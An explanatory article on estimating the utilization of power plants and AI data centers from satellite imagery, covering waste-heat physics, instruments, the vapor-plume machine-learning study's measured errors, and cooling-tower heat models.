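# Remote sensing of how hard industrial facilities and AI data centers are running

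## Capacity, utilization and what a sensor above a facility can record

Remote sensing is measurement from a distance, mostly with instruments on satellites or aircraft. Analysts have long used it to map industrial sites, for example to count a power station's cooling towers or track how fast a new data center is being built. Estimating how hard a site is working is more difficult. Several methods try to do so from the condensed steam, waste heat, exhaust gases and traffic that accompany production, and researchers have measured the errors of some of these methods at power plants, where the true output is on record. Interest has lately spread to data centers that train artificial intelligence (AI), partly because any treaty limiting AI training would need some way to check what a large cluster of chips is doing.

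If a satellite photographs a coal-fired power station on two cold mornings, once when it is idle and once at full output, both pictures show the same boiler house, turbine hall, towers, chimney, coal yard and power lines. The second also shows a white cloud above each cooling tower and perhaps a thinner one above the chimney, if the plant washes the sulfur out of its exhaust with water. At full output, an infrared image might also show that the towers are warm, and an instrument that measures gases might detect a trail of nitrogen dioxide downwind.

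Couture, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*, trained software on satellite images of this sort, each labeled "on" or "off" according to the electricity the plant had reported. The software often misclassified a running plant as idle when hot or dry air had kept the cloud from forming. Signs of activity can also outlast production. The National (2026) reported that after a fire shut down Kuwait's Al Zour refinery in 2023, thermal images showed less human activity the next day, but the flare stack was still active two weeks later.

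### Capacity, utilization and capacity factor

Capacity is the most that a facility can produce or consume, in megawatts (MW) for a power plant or a data center. Utilization, or load, is the share of that capacity in use, either at one moment or on average over a period. A power plant's average utilization over a period is called its capacity factor. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines this in its *Monthly Energy Review* (2024) as the energy the plant produced divided by what it would have produced at continuous full power. In an example from the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 1 MW generator could produce 8,760 megawatt-hours in a year, one for each hour. If it produces 5,000, its capacity factor is 0.57.

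Two plants with the same capacity factor can run very differently. A 1,000 MW plant that runs at full load for twelve hours a day and shuts down for the other twelve has a capacity factor of 0.5, as does a 1,000 MW plant that runs at 500 MW around the clock. A satellite passing over in mid-morning would observe the first plant at full load, if that plant runs during the day, and the second at half load.

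The gap between data centers' capacity and their actual use is large enough to matter nationally. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) lists 403 very large US sites with an average capacity of 39.9 MW, where capacity means the maximum load that a site's electrical equipment can deliver, including power for cooling. At full load all year, these sites would consume about 141 TWh (403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours). The paper's central assumption of 0.58 average utilization gives about 82 TWh, and its range of 0.48 to 0.70 gives 68 to 99 TWh. So even with every site located and its capacity estimated, the highest estimate of consumption is nearly 50% above the lowest.

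A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and it lasts weeks to months on thousands of chips. Because it runs day and night, average utilization over weeks could distinguish it from a brief burst of work. An observer can learn little from the load at any one moment.

### Where the energy goes

Most of the methods work because energy that enters a facility has to leave it again. A steam power plant uses heat from its fuel to boil water, drives a turbine with the steam, and then has to condense the steam. In *Conversations With the Coalition* (2023), an interview series from Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions by satellite, Jeremy Freeman of the nonprofit WattTime said that large boiler plants turn only 30 to 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity and have to discharge most of the rest as waste heat.

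A power plant's heat rate is the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that it needs to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a plant's efficiency is 3,412 divided by its heat rate, as EIA explains in *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* EIA's 2024 averages for US steam units range from 10,018 to 10,443 Btu per kilowatt-hour, or 33 to 34 percent efficiency. Gas-fired combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust of a gas turbine to raise steam for a second turbine, average 7,548 Btu, or about 45 percent.

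Heat rejection is the flow of waste heat from a facility to air or water. If P is the electrical output and η the efficiency, the plant takes in P/η of fuel energy and rejects

heat rejection = P × (1/η − 1).

A 1,000 MW steam plant at 33 percent efficiency rejects about 2,030 MW of heat, and a combined-cycle plant of the same output, at 45 percent, rejects about 1,220 MW. Some of this heat leaves through the chimney and the rest through the cooling system. An analyst who has measured the heat can calculate the plant's output as P = heat × η/(1 − η), but needs to know its efficiency, η, which is often uncertain and usually drops somewhat at part load. The EIA averages apply to full load.

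A data center's heat balance is simpler than a power plant's. Almost all the electricity it draws becomes heat, including what runs the pumps and fans, because computation stores almost no energy and the data leave as faint light in optical fibers. A site that draws 100 MW therefore rejects very nearly 100 MW of heat, and when the draw falls, the heat falls soon after. Unlike with a power plant, an observer doesn't need an efficiency figure to estimate electricity from heat. However, the signal is weaker, since a steam plant sheds about twice as much heat for each megawatt of electricity it generates.

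On-site generation adds to the heat released at a facility. Simple-cycle gas turbines, which have no steam stage, averaged 10,999 Btu per kilowatt-hour in the EIA figures, an efficiency of 31 percent. If a 100 MW data center runs on turbines next door, the turbines reject about 220 MW in hot exhaust, on top of the 100 MW from the servers.

### From a signal to an output

These methods all follow the same steps. The instrument records a signal, such as a patch of white pixels over a cooling tower. The analyst uses the signal to infer a physical activity (water is evaporating in the tower), then infers the load from that activity and estimates the output in megawatts from the load and the known capacity. WattTime and TransitionZero, both members of Climate TRACE, followed these steps with machine learning in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024). They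 then multiplied the generation by an emission factor, the mass of gas that a type of plant emits per unit of electricity, to estimate carbon dioxide emissions.

Each link adds its own error. A white roof beside a cooling tower can look like a plume. A plant whose towers cool without evaporating water produces no plume at any load, so if the database lists it as wet-cooled, the software will classify it as idle. Capacity figures also go out of date. Climate TRACE's *Bełchatów Power Station* (2024) lists the Polish station at 5,030 MW. The station retired a unit of 370 to 390 MW in 2019, and an analyst who still counted it would overstate output by 7 or 8 percent, regardless of image quality.

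The errors also compound. Suppose an analyst measures a steam plant's heat rejection with an error of 15 percent and assumes an efficiency of 33 percent when the true one is 36. The wrong efficiency makes the estimate of output about 12 percent too low. If the two errors are independent, a typical combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 19 percent. If both make the estimate too low, the combined error is about 25 percent. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of how cities add heat to the air, describes the same problem with satellite methods that infer human-made heat by subtracting all the natural flows, because any uncertainty in those flows carries over into the estimate.

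### What the instruments record

Satellites collect several kinds of radiation, and each bears on a different sign of activity.

Visible and near-infrared images record reflected sunlight. They show plumes, vehicles, stockpiles and construction, but only by day and through clear air. Shortwave infrared (roughly 1 to 2.5 micrometers) is also mostly reflected sunlight, except over flames and molten metal, which are hot enough to glow at these wavelengths.

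At longer wavelengths, a sensor mainly records radiation that the facility itself emits. Hotter objects radiate most strongly at shorter wavelengths. The peak is at about 10 micrometers for a roof at 20 °C and about 3 for steel at 700 °C. Thermal infrared, from about 8 to 14 micrometers, therefore suits surfaces at everyday temperatures. Mid-wave infrared, from about 3 to 5 micrometers, is more sensitive to hot objects, but by day it also includes reflected sunlight.

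Software has to correct thermal images for two effects before it can calculate land surface temperature, the temperature of the ground or roof rather than the air. The air absorbs part of the radiation on its way up, and materials at the same temperature radiate with different efficiency, called emissivity. Bare metal has low emissivity, so it looks colder than it is. Clouds block the view altogether, according to eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*.

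Gas spectroscopy measures gases by the sunlight they absorb. Carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide each absorb particular wavelengths, so analysts can calculate from the missing light how much of the gas is in the column of air below an instrument. They can then use the excess over a site and the wind speed to estimate the source rate, the mass of gas that the site emits per hour. Carbon dioxide is hard to measure this way because its natural background is large and variable. Each reading from NASA's OCO-2 satellite covers about a square mile, and the satellite's track is narrow. According to *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, one team used OCO-2 to obtain twenty usable snapshots of fourteen large power plants from 2014 to 2018.

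A satellite's usefulness for this purpose depends on three properties. Resolution is the ground width of one pixel, the smallest patch an image distinguishes. Revisit is the time between passes over the same site. Overpass time is the local hour of the pass, which is about the same each time for most imaging satellites.

| Satellite or instrument | What it records | Resolution | Revisit | Overpass (local time) |
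|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanetScope (a fleet of small commercial satellites) | Visible, near-infrared | About 3 m | Daily | 7:30–11:30 a.m. |
| Sentinel-2 (European, two satellites) | Visible to shortwave infrared | 10–60 m, by band | 5 days | About 10:30 a.m. |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US) | Visible to shortwave infrared; thermal infrared | 30 m; 100 m for thermal | 8 days for the pair | About 10:00–10:15 a.m. |
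| HotSat-2 (commercial, one satellite) | Mid-wave infrared | 3.5 m | On order | Day or night |
| TEMPO (US, above North America) | Nitrogen dioxide | Several km | About hourly in daylight | Stays above the same region |
| OCO-2 (US) | Carbon dioxide | About 1 square mile | 16 days | Early afternoon |

Resolution matters most for heat. A cooling unit 10 m square and 50 °C warmer than its surroundings fills one percent of a Landsat thermal pixel and raises that pixel's apparent temperature by only about half a degree. In a 3.5 m image, the same unit covers about eight pixels, which makes HotSat-2 the most interesting new instrument in the table. The British company SatVu opened it to customers on June 29, 2026, according to SatNews (2026), in *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*. Its camera works at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, but the standard way to retrieve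 an absolute sea surface temperature compares two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to remove the effect of water vapor, as *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes about data centers on the seabed. HotSat-2 is therefore better suited to comparing temperatures within a site than to measuring absolute temperatures. Landsat has the two thermal channels, but at 100 m, and its successor, Landsat 10, will not launch before 2031 on the schedule in the US Geological Survey's newsletter, *Latest in Landsat June 2026* (2026).

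A satellite's nominal revisit rate is a best case. With one pass every eight days, Landsat gives three or four images of a site in a month, and cloud may spoil half of them. Outages also interrupt coverage. USGS reports that Landsat 9 recorded nothing from October 17 to 22, 2025, after the spacecraft had gone into a protective shutdown. The overpass time causes a less obvious error. PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat all pass in the morning, so a power plant that raises its output every evening will look less busy than it is, and more images from the same hour will not correct this.

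### Errors and ground truth

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these methods by the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones. If four estimates of capacity factor are off by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, they are off by 0.2 on average, but the RMSE is 0.26.

An RMSE is hard to interpret without a baseline. Always guessing the average capacity factor of the plants in the WattTime and TransitionZero study would give an RMSE of 0.34 for single moments and 0.27 for 30-day averages, which have fewer extremes. A method with an RMSE of 0.26 on monthly averages would therefore be barely better than guessing the average, despite using satellite images. It also matters whether the errors are random or biased, because averaging many images reduces random error but does not remove bias, such as the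 underestimates that come with a hot, dry climate.

Measuring a remote method's error requires ground truth, meaning measurements from the site itself, which researchers use both to train the method and to check it. Ground truth for power plants is plentiful in some countries. WattTime and TransitionZero matched each satellite image to hourly or more frequent generation records from the United States, Europe and Australia, and counted a plant as "on" if it was producing more than 5 percent of its capacity. These records can be wrong. The researchers found a couple hundred images with an obvious plume above a plant that had reported zero generation, and left them out of the training data. That was probably right, but it also removed any cases where the record was correct and would have counted against the software.

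A utilization estimate can be hard to judge without ground truth. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents a night image of the Gorgon gas liquefaction plant in Australia as showing it "running at 50% operational capacity". The company gives no error or method for this figure, so readers cannot tell how much of it came from the heat in the image and how much from other information about the plant.

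Public records of how hard a facility is running are scarcer for data centers than for power plants. The gas turbines that supply data centers are a partial exception, because large US power plants have stack monitors that measure emissions continuously. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used readings from these monitors at seven US power plants to calibrate its satellite estimates, then applied the method to the gas plant that serves Colossus 2, a large AI data center. No comparable public record exists for the computers' load, so Guidi and colleagues had to work from four assumed utilization values for the 403 sites on their list.

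## Estimating power-plant output from vapor plumes with machine learning

Power plants, unlike data centers, have public output records, so researchers can use them to test how well load can be estimated from images. The idea predates the WattTime and TransitionZero study. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* traces it to a 2018 proof of concept by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, which used Planet Labs images to estimate emissions from coal plants in the European Union, the United States and China. Other groups then trained neural networks on Sentinel-2 images of European plants, but their data mixed several cooling types that gave inconsistent signals. The 2020 workshop paper by Couture, O'Connor and colleagues used single images, so it could only estimate a plant's activity at the moment a satellite passed.

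The 2024 study, which shares several authors with the 2020 paper, added a running 30-day average that combined images from three satellite systems, and a test of the result on plants not used in training. WattTime and TransitionZero then applied the method to 1,042 plants in 41 countries for the Climate TRACE inventory. These are only about 3 percent of the world's combustion power plants, but they emit roughly 32 percent of the sector's carbon dioxide.

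### Why vapor is a better signal than smoke

Smoke is a poor guide to how hard a plant is running. Exhaust from efficient plants and plants with pollution controls is hard to see at any load, and the appearance of other plants' exhaust depends on their fuel and equipment. Clouds of condensed water are more consistent, and they come mainly from two kinds of equipment.

A natural-draft cooling tower is a wide concrete shell that narrows partway up, used at some nuclear plants and large coal plants. Warm water from the plant's condenser falls through rising air, and some of it evaporates and leaves at the top. A wet scrubber, or wet flue-gas desulfurization unit, washes sulfur dioxide out of the exhaust with a watery slurry, so the gas leaves the chimney saturated with water. Both generally release more vapor when the plant generates more electricity, because the tower has more waste heat to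 shed and the scrubber treats exhaust from more coal.

Cooling-tower plumes are larger and wider than those from scrubbed chimneys, so the researchers built separate models for the two. A missing plume is also weaker evidence of an idle plant at a scrubbed chimney than at a wet cooling tower. A steam plant cannot run without some form of cooling, but it can run with its scrubber switched off if the operator is willing to break or sidestep the pollution rules.

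### How weather hides a plume

Water vapor is invisible until it condenses into the droplets that form a plume. Saturated air leaving a cooling tower at 35 °C contains about 40 grams of water per cubic meter. On a winter morning at 0 °C and 50 percent relative humidity, the surrounding air contains about 2 grams. An equal mixture of the two is at about 17.5 °C and contains about 21 grams, but air at that temperature can hold only about 15. Much of the surplus condenses, forming a thick white cloud above the tower.

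On a day at 35 °C and 20 percent humidity, an equal mixture of tower exhaust and outside air contains about 24 grams of water vapor per cubic meter and could hold 40, so no droplets form. The tower may still be releasing as much heat as it did in winter.

The researchers dealt with this by discarding images taken in unsuitable weather. They set the limits empirically, as *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* sets out, and excluded an image if any of the following held at the plant:

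- the temperature was 14 °C or more and the relative humidity 26 percent or less
- the temperature was 24 °C or more and the relative humidity 36 percent or less
- the temperature was 32 °C or more, at any humidity

They applied these weather limits only to scrubber plumes, which are fainter and disappear sooner than cooling-tower plumes. Together with the checks for cloud and image quality, the limits cut the number of PlanetScope images of scrubber plants by 36 percent, from 108,038 to 69,462. The number of images of tower plants, which had no weather limits, fell by 22 percent.

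The method uses temperature and humidity only to discard images taken in unsuitable weather. A scrubber plant in a hot, dry region may go weeks without a usable image, and the software then has to estimate its output from less data. The remaining images can still lead to wrong estimates, because plumes are smaller on a warm day just inside the limits than on a cold one. The software has no direct way to distinguish a plant at half load in cold, damp air from a plant at full load in mild air. Physical models of cooling towers, by contrast, take the weather as an input. Wind also stretches plumes, but the researchers left it out because it made no significant difference to the machine-learning models' performance, possibly because they had no precise wind data for each plant.

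### Plants, patches and labels

Before any image analysis, the method needs a list of plants with their locations, fuels, capacities, cooling systems and pollution controls. No existing database had all of this, so WattTime and TransitionZero worked with Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy infrastructure, to merge several. They resolved conflicts by checking newspaper articles and company announcements. They also marked every natural-draft cooling tower and wet-scrubbed chimney by hand, mostly on OpenStreetMap, a public map.

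The software uses those markings to cut out square patches around each tower or chimney, leaving out most of the plant. The patches come in several sizes, from 8 to 64 pixels wide in PlanetScope images (about 25 to 190 m on the ground) and from 4 to 32 pixels wide in Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images. The 2020 work had found that on/off classification was more accurate with patches than with an image of the whole site, which shows a lot of activity unrelated to generation.

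The researchers trained on plants that should give a clean signal. Each had at least 500 MW of capacity, at least half of it coal. Tower plants had to get at least 70 percent of their cooling from natural-draft towers, and scrubber plants had to have wet scrubbers on all their coal capacity. This left 74 tower plants (45 in Europe, 22 in the United States and 7 in Australia) and 99 scrubber plants (74 in the United States and 25 in Europe). Some plants are in both groups, so the total is 139.

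The researchers also removed scrubber plants that reported generating electricity but repeatedly showed little or no plume, a step that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. These plants were probably mislabeled or running with the scrubber off, so including them would have made the software less accurate. But nobody can apply this filter to a plant that doesn't report its output, so the errors measured on the training plants are only for scrubbers already known to work as expected. For unreported plants, the researchers could only flag those where neither the software nor a person looking at 100 random images had ever found a scrubber plume in favorable weather.

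The researchers labeled each training image from the plant's generation record and dropped images with no record within the preceding hour. A plant producing 1,200 MW out of 2,000 MW at that time got a capacity factor of 0.6 and the label "on". They set the threshold for "on" at 5 percent of capacity rather than zero because a few plants report very small amounts of generation when they are effectively shut down.

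Cloud-detection software often mistakes a large plume for a cloud, so the researchers accepted images with up to 20 percent cloud over the plant. A stricter limit would have excluded some of the images in which the plants were running hardest.

### Two kinds of image model

The study trained two kinds of machine learning model on these patches, each to classify a plant as on or off and to estimate its capacity factor.

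Gradient-boosted decision trees work from summary statistics of each image patch. These include the mean, spread and 90th percentile of brightness in each band, along with derived measures such as whiteness, which is zero when a pixel's red, green and blue values are equal and grows as they diverge. Each tree sorts images by a series of thresholds on these statistics, and boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain after the earlier ones.

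White roofs and pale concrete would confuse such a model, so the researchers also gave it a version of each image with the background removed. They took the median value of each pixel across 32 random images of the plant and subtracted it from the current image. This cancels out a white roof, which is white in nearly all 32 images, but leaves a plume that appears in only some of them.

Subtracting the median image works less well for a plant that almost never stops. If a vapor plume appears at a tower's mouth in more than half of the 32 images, the median image includes the plume, and subtracting it removes part of the signal. Plants were on in about 80 percent of the training images, so this must happen fairly often. The model also receives the unsubtracted statistics, which limits the problem, but the researchers did not measure the effect separately.

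Convolutional neural networks work directly on the pixels, passing small learned filters over each patch to pick out edges, textures and shapes. The network encodes each patch separately, and an "attention" layer then averages the encodings using weights that the network calculates. This suits plants where only some of the towers are in use.

Neural networks need a lot of training images, so the researchers started from two networks that others had already trained on related tasks. One was trained to sort aerial photographs by type of scene, including cloud, which looks something like a plume. It used only the red, green and blue bands. The other was trained to identify land cover from ten Sentinel-2 bands, but only on cloud-free images. The cloud-trained network did slightly better overall, and about as well as the decision trees.

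### From scattered images to a 30-day average

An image shows a plant at one instant, and usable images arrive irregularly. A second model, trained on the outputs of the image models, therefore estimates the plant's average capacity factor over the preceding 30 days, for each day.

The inputs are averages of the single-image estimates over several periods: the last 30, 60 and 180 days for tower plants, and the last 30, 60 and 365 days for scrubber plants, which have fewer usable images. Some of these averages give more weight to images where the on/off classification was clear. If the classifier's score runs from 0 (certainly off) to 1 (certainly on), an image's weight is

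weight = 2 × |score − 0.5|.

An image with a score of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, and an ambiguous one with a score of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.2. Other inputs include the share of images classified as "on". There are 162 inputs for tower plants and 324 for scrubber plants.

A linear regression combines them into a weighted sum, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes many of the weights to zero. When a plant has no usable images in some period, the software uses the average over the training plants. For plants with both towers and scrubbers, the final estimate counts the tower result twice and the scrubber result once. The plant's capacity is then used to convert this estimate to generation, and an emission factor for its fuel, turbine type and country to convert generation to carbon dioxide.

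The long periods make the estimate steadier, but they also mean that a "30-day" figure depends partly on what the plant was doing up to six months or a year earlier. If a plant went from half to full load three weeks ago, its estimate would probably lag behind. This is tolerable for annual emissions but would be a more serious drawback for detecting when a site began to run at full load.

### Measured errors for single images

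To test the method, the researchers divided the map into one-degree grid squares and split the squares, with all their plants, into four groups. They trained the models on two groups, tuned them on a third, and measured errors on the fourth, rotating the groups so that every plant was used for testing. This kept the test plants, and close neighbors with the same weather and landscape, out of the training data.

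The classification results are reported as mean average precision, which differs from the share of correct answers. Average precision for "on" is calculated by ranking the images from most to least confidently "on", measuring the fraction above each cutoff that really were on, and averaging those fractions. The same is done for "off", and the final score is the mean of the two. A model that gave every image the same confidence score would get 0.8 for "on", because 80 percent of the plants were on, and 0.2 for "off", for a mean of 0.5.

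The models scored 0.93 to 0.96 for towers and 0.84 to 0.90 for scrubbers on PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 images. Landsat 8 models did worse, at 0.81 to 0.90 for towers and scrubbers together, probably because Landsat 8 has 30 m pixels and there were fewer images. PlanetScope's 3 m pixels brought almost no improvement over Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels. PlanetScope's advantage is that it takes a picture nearly every day.

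Capacity factor is harder to estimate. For cooling towers, the RMSE per image was 0.20 to 0.22 on PlanetScope and Sentinel-2, compared with 0.34 from always guessing the average. For scrubbers, it was 0.26 to 0.30.

Part of this improvement comes simply from telling running plants from idle ones, and a rough calculation shows how much. The average capacity factor of the tower plants was 0.44. If a fifth of the images show plants at zero, then the running plants average about 0.55. Someone who knew only whether each plant was on, and guessed 0.55 for the running ones and zero for the rest, would have an RMSE of

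√(0.34² − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.55²) ≈ 0.26.

The tower models beat this figure, so they extract some information about the size of the load. The scrubber models do not beat the equivalent figure for their own plants, about 0.25. A scrubber plume in a single image seems to show little more than whether the plant is running, and is slightly unreliable even for that.

Classification scores also fell, to between 0.72 and 0.78, on 42 tower plants outside the training set in the United States, Europe, Australia and Türkiye. Many of these plants had been left out of training because they were small or used several types of cooling. A plant that cools partly with river water can run with a smaller plume, or none, so a drop is unsurprising. The capacity-factor error changed less, at 0.22 for PlanetScope, 0.23 for Sentinel-2 and 0.27 for Landsat.

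### Measured errors for months and years

In this summary of results for 2018 to 2022, averaging over 30 days reduces the error. Bias is the average of estimated minus true output, so a negative value means the method underestimated output.

| Test | Plants | RMSE of the 30-day estimate | RMSE of guessing the training average | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower plants, cross-validated | 73 | 0.149 | 0.272 | −0.014 |
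| Tower plants outside the training set | 104 | 0.199 | 0.273 | −0.075 |
| Scrubber plants, cross-validated | 97 | 0.196 | 0.270 | +0.012 |
| Scrubber plants outside the training set | 4 | 0.323 | 0.359 | −0.252 |

The results for the 104 outside tower plants deserve the most weight because they come closest to the method's intended use. An RMSE of 0.199 means a plant estimated at 0.6 could easily be at 0.4 or 0.8. The four outside scrubber plants, three in Türkiye and one in India, are too few to say much, but the estimates for them were not clearly better than guesses, and the bias was large.

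For whole years, the researchers replaced the training average with a more demanding baseline, the average capacity factor for plants of the same fuel in the same country, which anyone can calculate from published energy statistics. The satellite method did better in most regions, with errors of 0.17 against 0.22 for US training plants, 0.12 against 0.20 for European ones, and 0.14 against 0.20 for 50 plants in India, which had no plants in the training set. The Indian result is probably the best evidence that the method can work in a new country.

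When measured in electricity rather than capacity factor, however, the method was no better than national averages for European plants outside the training set (an RMSE of 1.39 TWh, against 1.27 for the averages) or for Australian plants. Across all 236 plants with annual records, the RMSE was 1.75 TWh a year, equivalent to a constant error of about 200 MW, or a fifth of the output of a 1,000 MW plant at full load.

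Annual errors are not much smaller than 30-day errors, even though a year contains about twelve times as many images. This suggests that much of the remaining error is a lasting bias specific to each plant.

### Failures from equipment and timing

Weather and faulty equipment records both cause lasting bias. Some scrubbers and cooling systems are dry, but a database can wrongly list them as wet. Dry versions are more common in arid places. The researchers found such mistakes when they investigated cases where a plant had reported generation but the software had confidently classified it as off. This check requires the plant's reported generation, so it finds errors mainly in countries that already publish such data.

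Software could in principle identify the cooling system from images instead. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) reported a mean accuracy of 87.5 percent across four cooling types at European plants. Accuracy was 99 percent for plants that cool with river or sea water but only 70 percent for mechanical-draft towers, which use fans and are much smaller than natural-draft towers. The 70 percent figure is imprecise because the data included only 22 mechanical-draft plants, but at that accuracy images would not resolve many doubtful database entries.

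The method also assumes that a plant's characteristics stayed fixed from 2015 to 2022, but a plant may add a scrubber or close a tower. The researchers therefore dropped plants that failed the selection criteria in any year.

The morning overpass causes a less visible error. The 30-day model learns from plants in the US, Europe and Australia how a mid-morning snapshot relates to average output. That relationship depends on how coal plants' output varies over the day to meet grid demand, so the estimate could be too high or too low in countries where coal plants follow a different daily schedule.

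### Why high load is the hardest case

The seven Australian training plants are the clearest case of underestimation. The method estimated their annual capacity factors 0.12 too low on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.20. The RMSE was 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.18 from using the national average for the fuel, so the satellite images did not improve on that published statistic here. The method also underestimated annual carbon dioxide emissions at six Australian plants by an average of 2.69 million tonnes.

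The researchers mainly attribute the Australian error to plants there running harder than the American and European plants that make up nearly all of the training set. They also note that the models rarely predict high capacity factors and tend toward middling values. The preprint adds that hot, dry weather and the hour of the satellite pass may also contribute. Seven plants are too few to separate these causes. India is also hot, and the bias there was only −0.03, which is some evidence against weather as the main cause. However, generation estimates for the Indian plants were 1.38 TWh a year too low on average, which suggests that the models underestimated the larger plants by more than the −0.03 bias implies.

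Some underestimation at high load is to be expected from any method of this kind, even in perfect weather. When a signal is noisy, the estimate that minimizes squared error lies somewhere between what the signal alone suggests and the average plant. Let m be the average capacity factor in the training set, y a plant's true capacity factor, and R² the share of the variation in load that the method accounts for. Plants with a true value of y then receive, on average, an estimate of about

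m + R² × (y − m).

For the tower plants, m is 0.44, and the cross-validated 30-day errors imply an R² of 1 − (0.149/0.272)², or 0.70. A plant running at 0.95 would get an estimate of about 0.80, and one running at 0.80 would get about 0.69. These estimates differ by 0.11, less than the method's typical error of 0.149, so a single 30-day estimate could not reliably tell the two plants apart. For scrubber plants, where R² is about 0.47, a true 0.95 would be estimated at about 0.70.

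The single-image estimates for the three Turkish scrubber plants were 0.30 to 0.41 too low. These plants ran at about 0.8 on average, while the scrubber plants in the training set averaged about 0.4 in Europe and 0.5 in the United States. The formula accounts for an underestimate of roughly 0.2. The rest must have another cause, perhaps weather or scrubbers that ran only part of the time.

These errors matter when the question is whether a site has run near full load for weeks. The method was built to add up emissions over many plants, where overestimates at lightly used plants partly offset underestimates at busy ones. At a single site near full load, nothing offsets the error, so the plant always looks only moderately busy. Someone checking compliance with a limit on operation would be falsely reassured. We would expect the same error from software trained on ordinary data centers and then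 applied to one in the middle of a large training run.

Training on more plants that run near capacity would help, and the researchers say they want to add more regions to the training set. An analyst could also compare a site with its own past, which would cancel any constant bias. The researchers recommend the data for relative comparisons and describe the estimates as reliable for telling low utilization from high. Bełchatów, the large Polish station, is a favorable example. Its 30-day capacity factor stayed above 0.45 from 2019 to 2022 and above 0.60 throughout 2022, and the tower model tracked it more than twice as accurately as the scrubber model did.

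### Plants with no visible plume

The coalition has since extended the method to fan-driven, or mechanical-draft, towers, as *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2026) describes. About 4 percent of the world's plants now have a usable signal, and they account for about 43 percent of the carbon dioxide from non-biomass power generation. The errors measured for natural-draft towers may not apply to mechanical-draft towers, which are smaller and harder to identify.

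For the other 96 percent of plants, the inventory estimates output without satellite observations of activity, by multiplying each plant's known capacity by the average capacity factor for that fuel in that country. Two 500 MW gas plants in the same country would get the same estimated output even if one ran all year and the other stood idle. The average is reasonable for national totals, but Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that it is more uncertain for single plants.

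The inventory's monthly figures warrant similar caution, because a smooth monthly series for a plant may contain no observations of that plant in those months. Lancellotti and colleagues describe general rules for filling gaps in all sectors. Where only an annual figure exists, the software spreads it over the months using a typical seasonal profile. Where months are missing, it copies values from neighboring periods or uses a national average.

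Across 7,163 power plants, estimates of annual carbon dioxide emissions ranged from 0 to 35 million tonnes, with an average error of 1.25 million tonnes. That error is about what a 300 MW coal plant running at half load emits in a year. It is modest for the largest plants but as large as the total annual emissions of many small ones.

The data guide for Climate TRACE's March 2026 release (Climate TRACE, 2026) describes a separate file that rates confidence in each plant's capacity factor on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Anyone using the inventory as evidence about a particular plant should check this rating first.

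## Calculating waste heat from cooling towers and cooling lakes

Trained models estimate a plant's output from the recorded output of other plants with similar plumes, which pulls their estimates for busy plants toward the average. An older approach uses the physics of the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat a tower or lake must be releasing to explain its temperature or the size of its plume. It needs no output records from other plants. Most of this work comes from Savannah River National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in South Carolina, and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State.

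Some of the funding came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government. The agency was interested in the cooling towers of suspected weapons programs, according to *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015). These towers often seemed to release little heat for their size, and many ran for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans off. Few measurements existed for towers running this way, so the agency paid for measurements at three towers on the Savannah River Site in 2004 and 2005.

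### How a mechanical-draft tower sheds heat

A mechanical-draft tower is usually a row of identical units, called cells, each with its own fan. Pumps bring warm water from the plant's condenser to the top of the cell, where nozzles spray it over the "fill". The fill is typically a plastic honeycomb that spreads the water into thin films. The fan draws outside air up through the fill. Some of the water evaporates, cooling the rest, which falls into a basin and returns to the condenser.

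The air leaves through the fan opening warmer than it entered and nearly saturated with vapor. Baffles below the fan catch the larger drops, so the plume consists almost entirely of droplets 2 or 3 micrometers wide.

Operators control the water temperature by switching fans off or, at some plants, slowing them. Warm air still rises through a cell whose fan is off, but it carries much less heat.

### The heat balance

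A plant's engineers can calculate the heat rejected by a cooling tower by multiplying the water's flow rate by its heat capacity and by the drop in its temperature across the tower. At a gas-fired plant that Savannah River researchers studied, 13.9 cubic meters of water pass through the tower each second, so each degree Celsius of cooling corresponds to about 58 MW.

An outside observer can measure neither the flow nor the temperatures. But apart from small losses, all the heat that leaves the water enters the air, so the observer can use the air instead:

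heat rejection = mass flow of air × (h_out − h_in).

Here h is the enthalpy, or heat content, of each kilogram of air, including the heat that went into evaporating its water vapor. For air at temperature T (in °C) with w kilograms of vapor per kilogram of dry air, it is approximately

h = 1.006 T + w × (2501 + 1.86 T) kilojoules per kilogram of dry air.

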